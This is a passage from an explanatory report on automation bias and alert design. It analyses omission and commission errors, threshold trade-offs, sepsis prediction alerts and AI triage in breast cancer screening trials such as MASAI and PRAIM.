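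Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment could measure commission errors but not omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the AI raised no alert. Participants who received advice always received a label, right or wrong. Those in the control condition received none, but they couldn't revise their answers.

Most of the experiments in this section have the same gap, because their aids never missed a problem by giving no output. The life-support aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis for every fault. Every mammogram in the study by Dratsch and colleagues came with a suggested rating, every tissue image came with a percentage, and every emissions table came with a figure. The exceptions are Skitka's cockpit experiments, the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues and the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, where the aids sometimes gave no alert when there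 was something to find.

One reason for the gap is how researchers measure automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues counted correct answers that people abandoned for the AI's wrong ones, a method they took from an influential 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. This measure is sensible because it isolates errors that people would probably not have made alone, but it can count only commission errors. Studies of classification aids are also bound to focus on commission errors, because the software labels every case it is given.

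The many experiments that found commission errors are therefore not evidence that these errors are more common than omission errors. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) write that in medicine, wrong AI output carries a much higher risk than an AI's failure to detect something. That may be true for some tasks, but an experiment in which the AI always gives an answer can't test it.

The experiments that measured both omission and commission errors had conflicting results. Students in Skitka's first experiment had equal opportunities to make each type of error and made more commission errors. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers did worse with AI than without it when the AI missed a cancer, but not when it marked a healthy woman.

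Even a reliable comparison of this kind would not show which error is more frequent in practice, because that also depends on how often the aid fails in each way:

omission errors = problems the aid does not flag × chance that the person misses them

commission errors = wrong labels × chance that the person accepts them

Suppose an aid fails to flag 20 real problems in a year and gives 5 wrong labels (invented numbers). At the rates in Skitka's experiment (41% for omission and 65% for commission), people would miss about 8 of the 20 problems and accept about 3 of the 5 wrong labels. Omission errors would be more than twice as common, even though a wrong label was more likely to cause an error than a problem the aid missed. If the aid instead gave 20 wrong labels and failed to flag only 5 problems, people would make 13 commission errors and about 2 omission errors.

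## How does the alert threshold trade one error for another?

Any aid that turns scores into alerts, whether it marks spots on a mammogram or flags social media posts, needs a threshold, and somebody has to choose it. The threshold partly determines whether the aid's errors are mostly missed problems or mostly false alarms.

In practice, some harmless cases score higher than some real targets, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once takes a model that is better at telling targets from harmless cases.

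### Why most alerts are false when targets are rare

For the person who receives an alert, the important number is the share of alerts that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value:

share of alerts that are true = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

The share of alerts that are true depends heavily on prevalence. In an invented example, an aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 cases, of which 50 contain a target. It flags 45 of the 50 targets and 995 of the 9,950 harmless cases, so only 4% of its alerts are true. If half of the cases contained a target, as in many laboratory experiments, 90% of the same aid's alerts would be true.

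Suppose a hospital raises the threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 97%. The aid now gives 40 true alerts and about 299 false ones, so the share of alerts that are true rises to 12%. The alerts that disappear were much less likely to be true than the average alert, since only 5 of about 700 were true.

The aid leaves 5 targets unflagged at the lower threshold and 10 at the higher one, but the number of missed targets also depends on the people using the aid, who dismiss some true alerts and find some targets that it didn't flag. The next table assumes that they dismiss 30% of true alerts at the lower threshold, where false alarms are common, and 15% at the higher one. It also assumes that they overlook 60% of unflagged targets at both thresholds.

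| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 45 | 40 |
| False alerts | 995 | about 299 |
| Targets flagged but dismissed | 13.5 | 6 |
| Targets unflagged and overlooked | 3 | 6 |
| Targets missed in the end | 16.5 | 12 |

People miss fewer targets with the higher threshold, even though the aid misses twice as many. The kind of error also changes. At the lower threshold, the aid flags more than four-fifths of the missed targets, but a person dismisses the alert. A dismissal is a misclassification if the person looked at the case and judged it harmless, but a missed cue if they closed the alert without looking.

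The result depends almost entirely on the dismissal rates. Even if people overlooked every unflagged target, the higher threshold would lead to fewer misses, 16 instead of 18.5. But if people dismissed 15% of true alerts at both thresholds, the lower threshold would lead to fewer misses, 9.75 instead of 12. The two thresholds lead to the same number of misses if people dismiss 20% of true alerts at the lower one and 15% at the higher one. The case for the higher threshold therefore depends on how much more often false alarms make people dismiss true alerts, if they do at all.

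### Do false alarms damage both reliance and compliance?

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance with an aid's alerts from reliance on its silence. In principle, compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms would then make a person warier of alerts, but the person would trust the aid's silence as much as before.

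Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are independent. They asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 test trials, and the students had to report each failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials but made opposite kinds of error, and the students knew which kind to expect.

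| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures announced | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| True alarms that students rejected | 7% | 0% |
| Unannounced failures that students missed | none occurred | 5% |
| Average response time after a true alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

By these rates, students missed about three of the 40 failures with the aid that announced all of them, and fewer than two with the aid that announced only eight. Students also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Overall, students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid, while those with the miss-prone aid were not significantly worse.

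The false alarms also reduced reliance. Because this aid never missed a failure, students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent and concentrated on the joystick. But they tracked the target significantly worse during silent periods than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they were still checking the gauge. Misses reduced only reliance, and students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid. According to Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, also found that many false alarms drew pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

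Lower reliance can help, since someone who doesn't trust an aid when it gives no alert may find targets that it missed. In the invented example, though, people would still miss more targets at the lower threshold, even if the false alarms made them watchful enough to find all five unflagged ones. They would miss the 13.5 flagged targets that they dismissed, compared with 12 in total at the higher threshold.

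Each imperfect aid in that experiment made only one kind of error. In 2012, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested aids that made both (*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*). They showed 60 students blurred grids of digits and asked whether each contained a 3. A red cue before the image meant that the aid had detected a 3, and a green cue meant that it had not. In two of the groups, 90% of green cues were correct, but 95% of red cues were correct in one group and 75% in the other. Students in the first group relied on the green cues, while students in the second made no measurable use of them, although the green cues were just as accurate. Changing the accuracy of the green cues, by contrast, did not affect how students responded to red ones.

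Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more. People who respond to a false alarm find out at once that nothing is wrong, but when the system misses something, they may never learn of it. Wiczorek and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the students in their study saw a cue in every aided trial and learned afterwards whether their answer was right. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them reluctant to rely on an "all clear".

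Other experiments found the opposite pattern. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes one by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made as many misses as false alarms. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey found that small changes in how often the aid was right when it gave no alarm affected people's behaviour more than large changes in how often its alarms were right.

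The disagreement probably stems partly from whether people can check an alarm. Schuler describes later experiments in which Manzey and colleagues varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. When few alarms were true and participants could not check them, they ignored many, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. But when the researchers made the other task more demanding, participants began to ignore alarms again. An endoscopist can check a false polyp alert by glancing at the screen, whereas a nurse on a busy ward may have to leave one patient to examine another.

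None of these experiments establishes the dismissal rates in the invented example. Dixon and colleagues' students rejected only 7% of true alarms, but 56% of the alarms they heard were true, and the gauge was right in front of them. Schuler's analysis of 22 studies allows a rough check of the assumed drop in dismissals from 30% to 15%. When the share of true alarms rose by ten percentage points, people accepted about seven points more of the alarms without checking them. Raising the threshold in the example increases the share of true alerts by only 7.5 points, so people would accept about 5.5 points more of the alerts without checking them.

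If dismissals fell by the same 5.5 points, from 30% to 24.5%, the higher threshold would lead to 15.8 misses instead of 16.5, a much smaller advantage than the table suggests. The comparison is loose because a person who doesn't accept an alarm blindly may still accept it after checking, so unchecked acceptance and dismissal don't necessarily change together.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

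Wickens and Dixon made the best-known estimate of when an aid becomes worse than no aid. According to Schuler, they collected 35 results from 20 studies and used regression to relate an aid's reliability (the share of cases it got right) to the change in people's performance. The benefit of the aid disappeared at a reliability of about 70%, and below that people diagnosed problems less accurately with the aid than without it.

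This figure is an average across very different tasks, and reliability explained only 41% of the variation in results. It also doesn't account for which errors an aid makes. Both imperfect aids in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues were 60% reliable, so by this figure both should have done harm, but only the one prone to false alarms significantly reduced students' ability to detect failures. Schuler adds that the estimate did not account for whether people could check an alarm.

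A minimum accuracy of 70% is also a very weak test when targets are rare. In the invented example, the aid is right in 90% of cases at the lower threshold and 97% at the higher one, so it passes at both. An aid that never gave an alert would be right in 99.5% of cases and pass too, because 9,950 of the 10,000 cases contain no target.

People don't always get the full benefit of a highly reliable aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people received a yes-or-no judgement from an accurate aid, with an estimate of how certain it was. They used this advice so inefficiently that they performed close to the worst strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements with each other much better. The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study would also have done better by just following the cues, even in the groups where one kind of cue was right 90%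 of the time and the other 95%.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals face these choices when they use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a US company that makes software for patient records, sells one of the most widely used models. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital decides which score triggers an alert.

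Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. About 3% of the visits involved sepsis. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model would flag 60% of patients with sepsis before onset. Of the patients it flagged, 13% to 26% had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version at the same sensitivity. Changing the first version's threshold could not have produced this improvement.

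The ratio of false alerts to true ones is higher if one counts alerts instead of patients. A patient who stays for days receives hundreds of scores, and many can exceed the threshold. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made both counts for 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using a version of the model that had not been adapted to local patients. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour. A hospital that looked only at the per-stay figure would badly underestimate how much work the alerts create for its staff.

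The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by the tests and antibiotics that doctors ordered. An alert that prompted a doctor to order them could therefore be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis, although recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how a single model's results change with the threshold. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits in another Boston-area health system without showing clinicians the scores. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their percentages and the 5,832 visits that involved sepsis.

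| | Threshold of 9 | Threshold that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 82.4% | 60% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 11.4% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis not flagged | about 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| Patients flagged without sepsis | about 37,000 | about 14,000 |

The lower threshold would flag about 1,300 more patients with sepsis and 23,000 more without it, or roughly 18 false alerts for each additional sepsis case flagged.

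Whether those 1,300 patients would benefit depends on how the extra alerts affect staff. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving too many that are false or unimportant. If staff dismissed 15% of true alerts at the higher threshold and overlooked 60% of unflagged cases, as in the invented example, the lower threshold would prevent misses as long as staff dismissed less than about 27% of true alerts. Nobody knows whether dismissals would stay below that level, because Dutta and colleagues kept the scores hidden, as did the hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study. Wong and colleagues studied live alerts but did not measure how often staff dismissed them. The three studies show that the conditions for alert fatigue exist, but not how many cases of sepsis it causes staff to miss.

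Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing repeat alerts. In their simulation, an eight-hour silence after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. But when Tuttle and colleagues silenced the model for eight hours after an alert, its hour-by-hour accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. They think that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and that the silence then hides a true one. Silencing alerts so that staff dismiss fewer of them can therefore cause omission errors instead.

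In the first hour, the model can't flag some patients at any threshold, because it gives no usable score if their blood count isn't back yet. At the four health systems, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis already met the criteria for it during that hour.

### Who bears the cost of each error?

When the aid misses a case, the patient is usually the one harmed most. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality. A false alert takes up staff time, can lead doctors to treat a patient unnecessarily, and may make other patients wait longer while staff check it. Dutta and colleagues therefore describe alerts at a sensitive threshold as a possible benefit to the few patients who develop sepsis and a burden on the many who don't.

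Any threshold implies a judgement about how many false alerts one additional case is worth. A hospital that chose the lower threshold in the table would be accepting about 18, even if nobody there had done the calculation. Statistical rules for finding a "balanced" threshold imply the same kind of judgement. Dutta and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 9 with a standard rule that balances sensitivity against specificity. If a rule gives a percentage point of each the same weight, 58 patients with sepsis count as much as 1,927 without it, because patients without sepsis are 33 times as numerous. Using the rule would therefore mean accepting up to 33 false alerts to flag one more case. Some hospitals might think that reasonable, but the figure reflects how rare sepsis is, not how much harm a false alert or a missed case does.

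The same alert threshold can catch different shares of cases in different health systems. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one system and at 29, 35 and 37 in the others. A threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in the first system and more than 60% in the rest.

Within a hospital, a single threshold can also miss a larger share of sepsis cases in one group of patients and raise more false alerts in another. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, a threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the 35% is based on only 54 cases. Among patients without sepsis, it flagged 32% of the older group and fewer than 1% of the younger one. A lower threshold for younger adults would catch more of their sepsis cases, but staff would then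 have to check more false alerts in a group where fewer than one hospital stay in a hundred involves sepsis.

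## What happens when AI decides which medical images get close attention?

An alert threshold determines whether a person is alerted to a case that is already in front of them. In triage, the AI's score can also determine who examines a case, how soon, and whether anyone does. If the software gives a low score to an image that contains a tumour, it has misclassified the image. If a radiologist never opens the image because of that score, the software's misclassification leads to a human omission, since the radiologist never assesses the tumour.

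Hospitals and screening programmes use scores in four ways, and the harm from a low score on a real cancer is different in each.

| Use of the score | What it changes | What happens to a cancer with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a worklist | When someone reads the image | It waits behind other images |
| Assigning one reader or two | How many people read it | The second reader never sees it |
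| Clearing normal images | Whether anyone reads it | Nobody sees it |
| Sending high scores to extra review | Whether it gets an additional check | It gets the same attention as before |

Reordering does the least damage, as long as the AI flags few cases. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* describes how Diana Miglioretti's team tested whether two commercial algorithms could pick out women for further imaging on the day of their mammogram. The algorithms flagged 2% of examinations, which contained half of the cancers that screening found. The women with the other half would have waited in the ordinary queue, but hardly any longer than before, because moving two images in a hundred to the front pushes each of the others back by two places at most. If the software flagged 20 in a hundred, an unflagged image could move back by 20 places. That might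 not matter for a mammogram, but it could for a scan of a patient with bleeding in the brain.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI score could determine which mammograms need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the procedure and the results for the first 80,000 women.

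The researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score. They first read the images without prompts. If the score was 8 or higher, they then read them with prompts on suspicious areas. The researchers told the radiologists to recall women whose scores were in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

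| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

In the AI group, only 7% of the examinations were read by two radiologists, but those contained 85% of the cancers found. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in that group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it. They recalled 617 women in the AI group and 614 in the control group who turned out not to have cancer, so the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

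Those figures could not show how many cancers the radiologists had missed. To find out, the researchers had to wait two years and count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round was due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this count for the full trial of about 106,000 women. The table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

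| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this difference, unlike the rise in sensitivity, was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at a later tumour stage (38 against 48), although the researchers did not formally test these differences.

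### Why sensitivity rose more than misses fell

MASAI's sensitivity figures are the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Combined with the sensitivity figures, these counts imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it.

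Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next round, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that a later screening round would have found, or ones that would never have harmed the woman. If the interval cancer rate had not changed, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%.

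The benefit of these earlier detections is uncertain. The European panel describes most of the additional cancers as small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, and regards finding them as a benefit. But in the interim results, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never do, and treating those harms patients without benefiting them.

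MASAI is good evidence that this way of reading does not cause many more misses overall, even with far fewer readings. It can't show what caused the remaining misses, because the AI group differed from the control group in several ways at once. Most examinations had one reader instead of two, which should increase misses. Radiologists also saw prompts and scores and were told to recall the highest-scoring women, which should reduce misses. The prompts could easily have prevented enough misses to offset any added by single reading.

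An interval cancer is not necessarily a reader's mistake. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which about 20 to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Other cancers were faint, invisible or not yet there. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists sorted the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives. Reviews of old images like this one can't show whether a reader missed a cue or saw it and misclassified it.

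If 20 to 30% of interval cancers in MASAI were also clear enough for better reading to have caught them, that would be only about 19 to 28 of the 93 in the control group. A fall of 11, if real, would then be a large share of what any reading aid could achieve.

### Cancers that the AI tagged as normal

The German PRAIM study shows more about what happens to cancers that software scores as low risk, because radiologists still read all of those examinations. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared only if a radiologist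 had judged the examination unsuspicious.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They also recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group.

The software also scored the control group's examinations, so the ones it tagged as normal can be compared between the two groups. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts and are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

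| Examinations tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. One explanation is that the "normal" tag reassured them. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. However, normal images are quicker to read anyway, and nobody measured reading times in the control group.

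The recall rates don't fit that explanation very well. If the tag had made radiologists more reluctant to recall women, they should have recalled a smaller share than in the control group, but they recalled a slightly larger one. Radiologists could also see the tag in the worklist before they chose a viewer, and some read the normal examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. A radiologist who doubted a tag may also have switched, which would have moved that woman's cancer into the control group. With only 45 cancers in total, chance is also a possible explanation.

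The 20 cancers also include only those that the software missed and a radiologist caught. The study required just 200 days of follow-up and did not report interval cancers, so its figures leave out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been higher than in the control group, by 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. In the raw counts, the programme would have missed 20 more cancers and spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall, or about 94 for each additional cancer missed.

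### Extra review for high scores

The safety net, by contrast, helped catch cancers that a radiologist had missed. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had already judged many of these suspicious, so the alert appeared for only 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of those alerts and rejected the other 1,156. After further discussion, the programme recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer, accounting for 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

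Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong for some of them, because each examination had two readers, and the second might have found the cancer without the alert. The study also can't show whether each alert corrected a missed cue or a misclassification, since an alert can correct either.

A cancer can still be missed after a correct alert if the radiologist rejects the alert or colleagues decide against a recall at the consensus conference. Only longer follow-up will show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

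Other programmes have sent high-scoring examinations to extra review without asking the original reader to reconsider. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, examinations above a set score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The ScreenTrustMRI trial offered places to women whose mammograms radiologists had called negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to an additional MRI scan or none, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Hospitals can also run the software after the radiologist has signed the report, as Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) did in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*.

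These designs take no attention away from low-scoring images, so they create new omissions only if readers become less careful because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. However, they take more time. In the GEMINI study, an additional AI read increased the number of cancers found but raised workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

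### Images that nobody reads

Clearing images automatically saves the most work, and it turns the software's errors into human omissions most directly. For colonoscopy, the formula for finding a polyp needed a term for whether the camera showed it. Triage needs a similar term, *r*, for the chance that the software passes a target on to a reader:

P(found and correctly named) = r × a × c

*r* is 1 when radiologists read every image. If software clears some images without a radiologist reading them, *r* equals the software's sensitivity, and even a skilled and careful radiologist can't make up for a low value.

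A prospective study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 tested using AI to decide which mammograms radiologists read. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations and the software cleared the rest. The strategy found 15% more cancers than standard reading but also led to nearly 15% more recalls.

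OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts behind that average. Of the 252 cancers found by the two strategies combined, 54 were found only with the AI strategy and 24 only with standard reading. The software had scored 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist saw them under the AI strategy. Radiologists found all 11 with standard reading, so the tumours were visible to people, although most were subtle. A radiologist presumably did read the other 13 under the AI strategy but did not recall the women. Overall, the AI strategy found 30 more cancers than standard reading but added 11 omissions that standard reading would have prevented.

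Any such count leaves out cancers that both strategies missed. *Triage with AI*, an analysis of 114,229 mammograms, uses two rates to separate those cancers from the ones that only triage missed. The gross false omission rate is the chance that a woman whom the AI rules out has breast cancer. The net rate counts only the cancers that a radiologist would have caught in ordinary care, so it measures the harm that triage adds. But the net rate makes a triage system look better if the radiologists it replaces miss many cancers, so the paper also estimates it for hypothetical radiologists who detect 30% more cancers.

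*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* pooled studies of software that handles some chest X-rays without a radiologist. On average, the software handled 42.3% of the images, and its sensitivity to abnormal images was 97.8% (95% CI 94.8 to 99.1). The share it handled ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, depending largely on whether the images came from ordinary screening or from patients more likely to be ill. The share was 54.8% in one study of over half a million X-rays from routine practice.

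The review compares the software's sensitivity with that of radiologists, which ranges from 53.6% to 95.5% depending on their experience and the disease. This comparison favors the software because radiologists have to decide what is wrong with the patient, while triage software only has to avoid calling an abnormal image normal. It can do that by referring any doubtful image for closer review.

In an invented example that applies this average, 1,000 of 10,000 chest X-rays are abnormal, and the software clears 4,230 images, including 22 abnormal ones. If a radiologist would have noticed 85% of those 22, automatic clearance loses about 19 findings. If the 22 are mostly faint and a radiologist would have noticed only 30%, it loses about 7. The radiologist still reads the other 978 abnormal images and, at 85% sensitivity, misses about 147. These ordinary misses far outnumber the ones that clearance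 adds, so clearing normal images would be worthwhile if the time saved made radiologists even slightly more accurate on the rest. Whether the extra time has that effect depends partly on how people search for rare things.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

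Professional training doesn't prevent the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, used 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer. Radiologists read the cases as a set in an experimental session, and also one at a time over many months, mixed into the hospital's normal screening work. They had agreed to this in advance but didn't know which cases were part of the study. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than twice the rate in the experimental session, and suggests that low prevalence may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. The two settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, have tried harder with what seemed to be real patients.

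The effect involves both misclassifications and missed cues. False alarms fall as misses rise, which suggests that people set a higher threshold for reporting a target and so misclassify more of the targets they see. They also stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that many of the extra misses are missed cues, because people never inspected those targets.

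In principle, clearing normal images should help, because cancers become more common among the images that remain, but they would still be rare. If 0.4% of women in a screening programme have cancer and the software clears half of the women's images without missing a cancer, prevalence among the rest rises only to 0.8%. To raise prevalence to 10%, a level at which people in the laboratory still missed 16% of targets, the software would have to clear 96% of the women's images without missing a cancer. In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 59% of examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 1.6% of the rest, compared with 0.6% of the whole group.

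### Vigilance in the low-risk and high-risk groups

Sorting women by score can change cancer prevalence much more than removing half of them, and in MASAI it created both a high-prevalence group and a low-prevalence group. Radiologists found cancer in 7.2% of the women with a score of 10, but in only 0.02% of those with scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist who read 5,000 of the low-scoring examinations would find about one cancer. Most of the radiologists in the trial read at least 5,000 cases a year.

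Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and designed the trial to take advantage of this. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is very unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that a woman has the highest score. Lång and colleagues conclude that the scores and prompts did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate stayed the same. Accepting wrong prompts would have raised that rate, but missing cancers because of reassuringly low scores would have left it unchanged or lowered it, so the rate cannot be used to rule out this second kind of bias.

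The radiologists often overrode high scores. They were told to recall nearly all of the highest-scoring women but recalled only 189 of 490. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. In the high-risk group as a whole, half of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 8% of those recalled from the single-reading group.

In the low-risk group, there is no second reader to catch a cancer that the first misses through inattention. On average, removing the second reader seems to cause few additional missed cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, an increase of about a tenth. At that rate, a second reader would have found three or four cancers beyond the 36 that single readers found in the interim analysis, but this would have required nearly 37,000 more readings. However, this estimate comes from ordinary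 screening. If a low score makes the only reader less attentive, a second reader who did not know the score would find more additional cancers than the estimate suggests.

The GEMINI study modelled a similar system, with one human reader instead of two for some women, and estimated that it would cut the workload by 44% and miss one cancer compared with routine double reading. This kind of modelling can't easily capture changes in the reader's behaviour, such as the small changes in gaze that Taib and colleagues measured when AI failed to mark a cancer.

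MASAI could still provide a direct test. The software never scored the control group's mammograms during the trial, so nobody knows which women in that group would have had a single reader. Lång and colleagues planned to store the images to reanalyse with newer software. If they also ran the trial's original software on the control group, they could compare interval cancers between low-scoring women cleared by one reader who saw the score and low-scoring women cleared by two readers who did not.

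That comparison matters because the low-risk group may contain more than half of the cancers that screening still misses. In earlier studies of the same software version, 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. If the same was true in MASAI, only one radiologist read the examinations for about 45 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers, though most of those tumours may have been too faint for anyone to find.

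Newer software has not changed this proportion. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. Version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5% and 44.5%. A programme that upgraded would therefore send more of the cancers that radiologists already find to two readers, but about as many interval cancers as before would go to only one. That reader would also see cancers even less often than MASAI's readers did, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the prevalence effect has proved difficult to reduce. Short bursts of practice on images with many targets, with feedback on every answer, have helped in the laboratory and may have helped airport baggage screeners. When *Use-inspired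 basic research in medical image perception* appeared, its researchers had not yet been able to try this practice with radiologists.

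## What changes when AI filters content before moderators see it?

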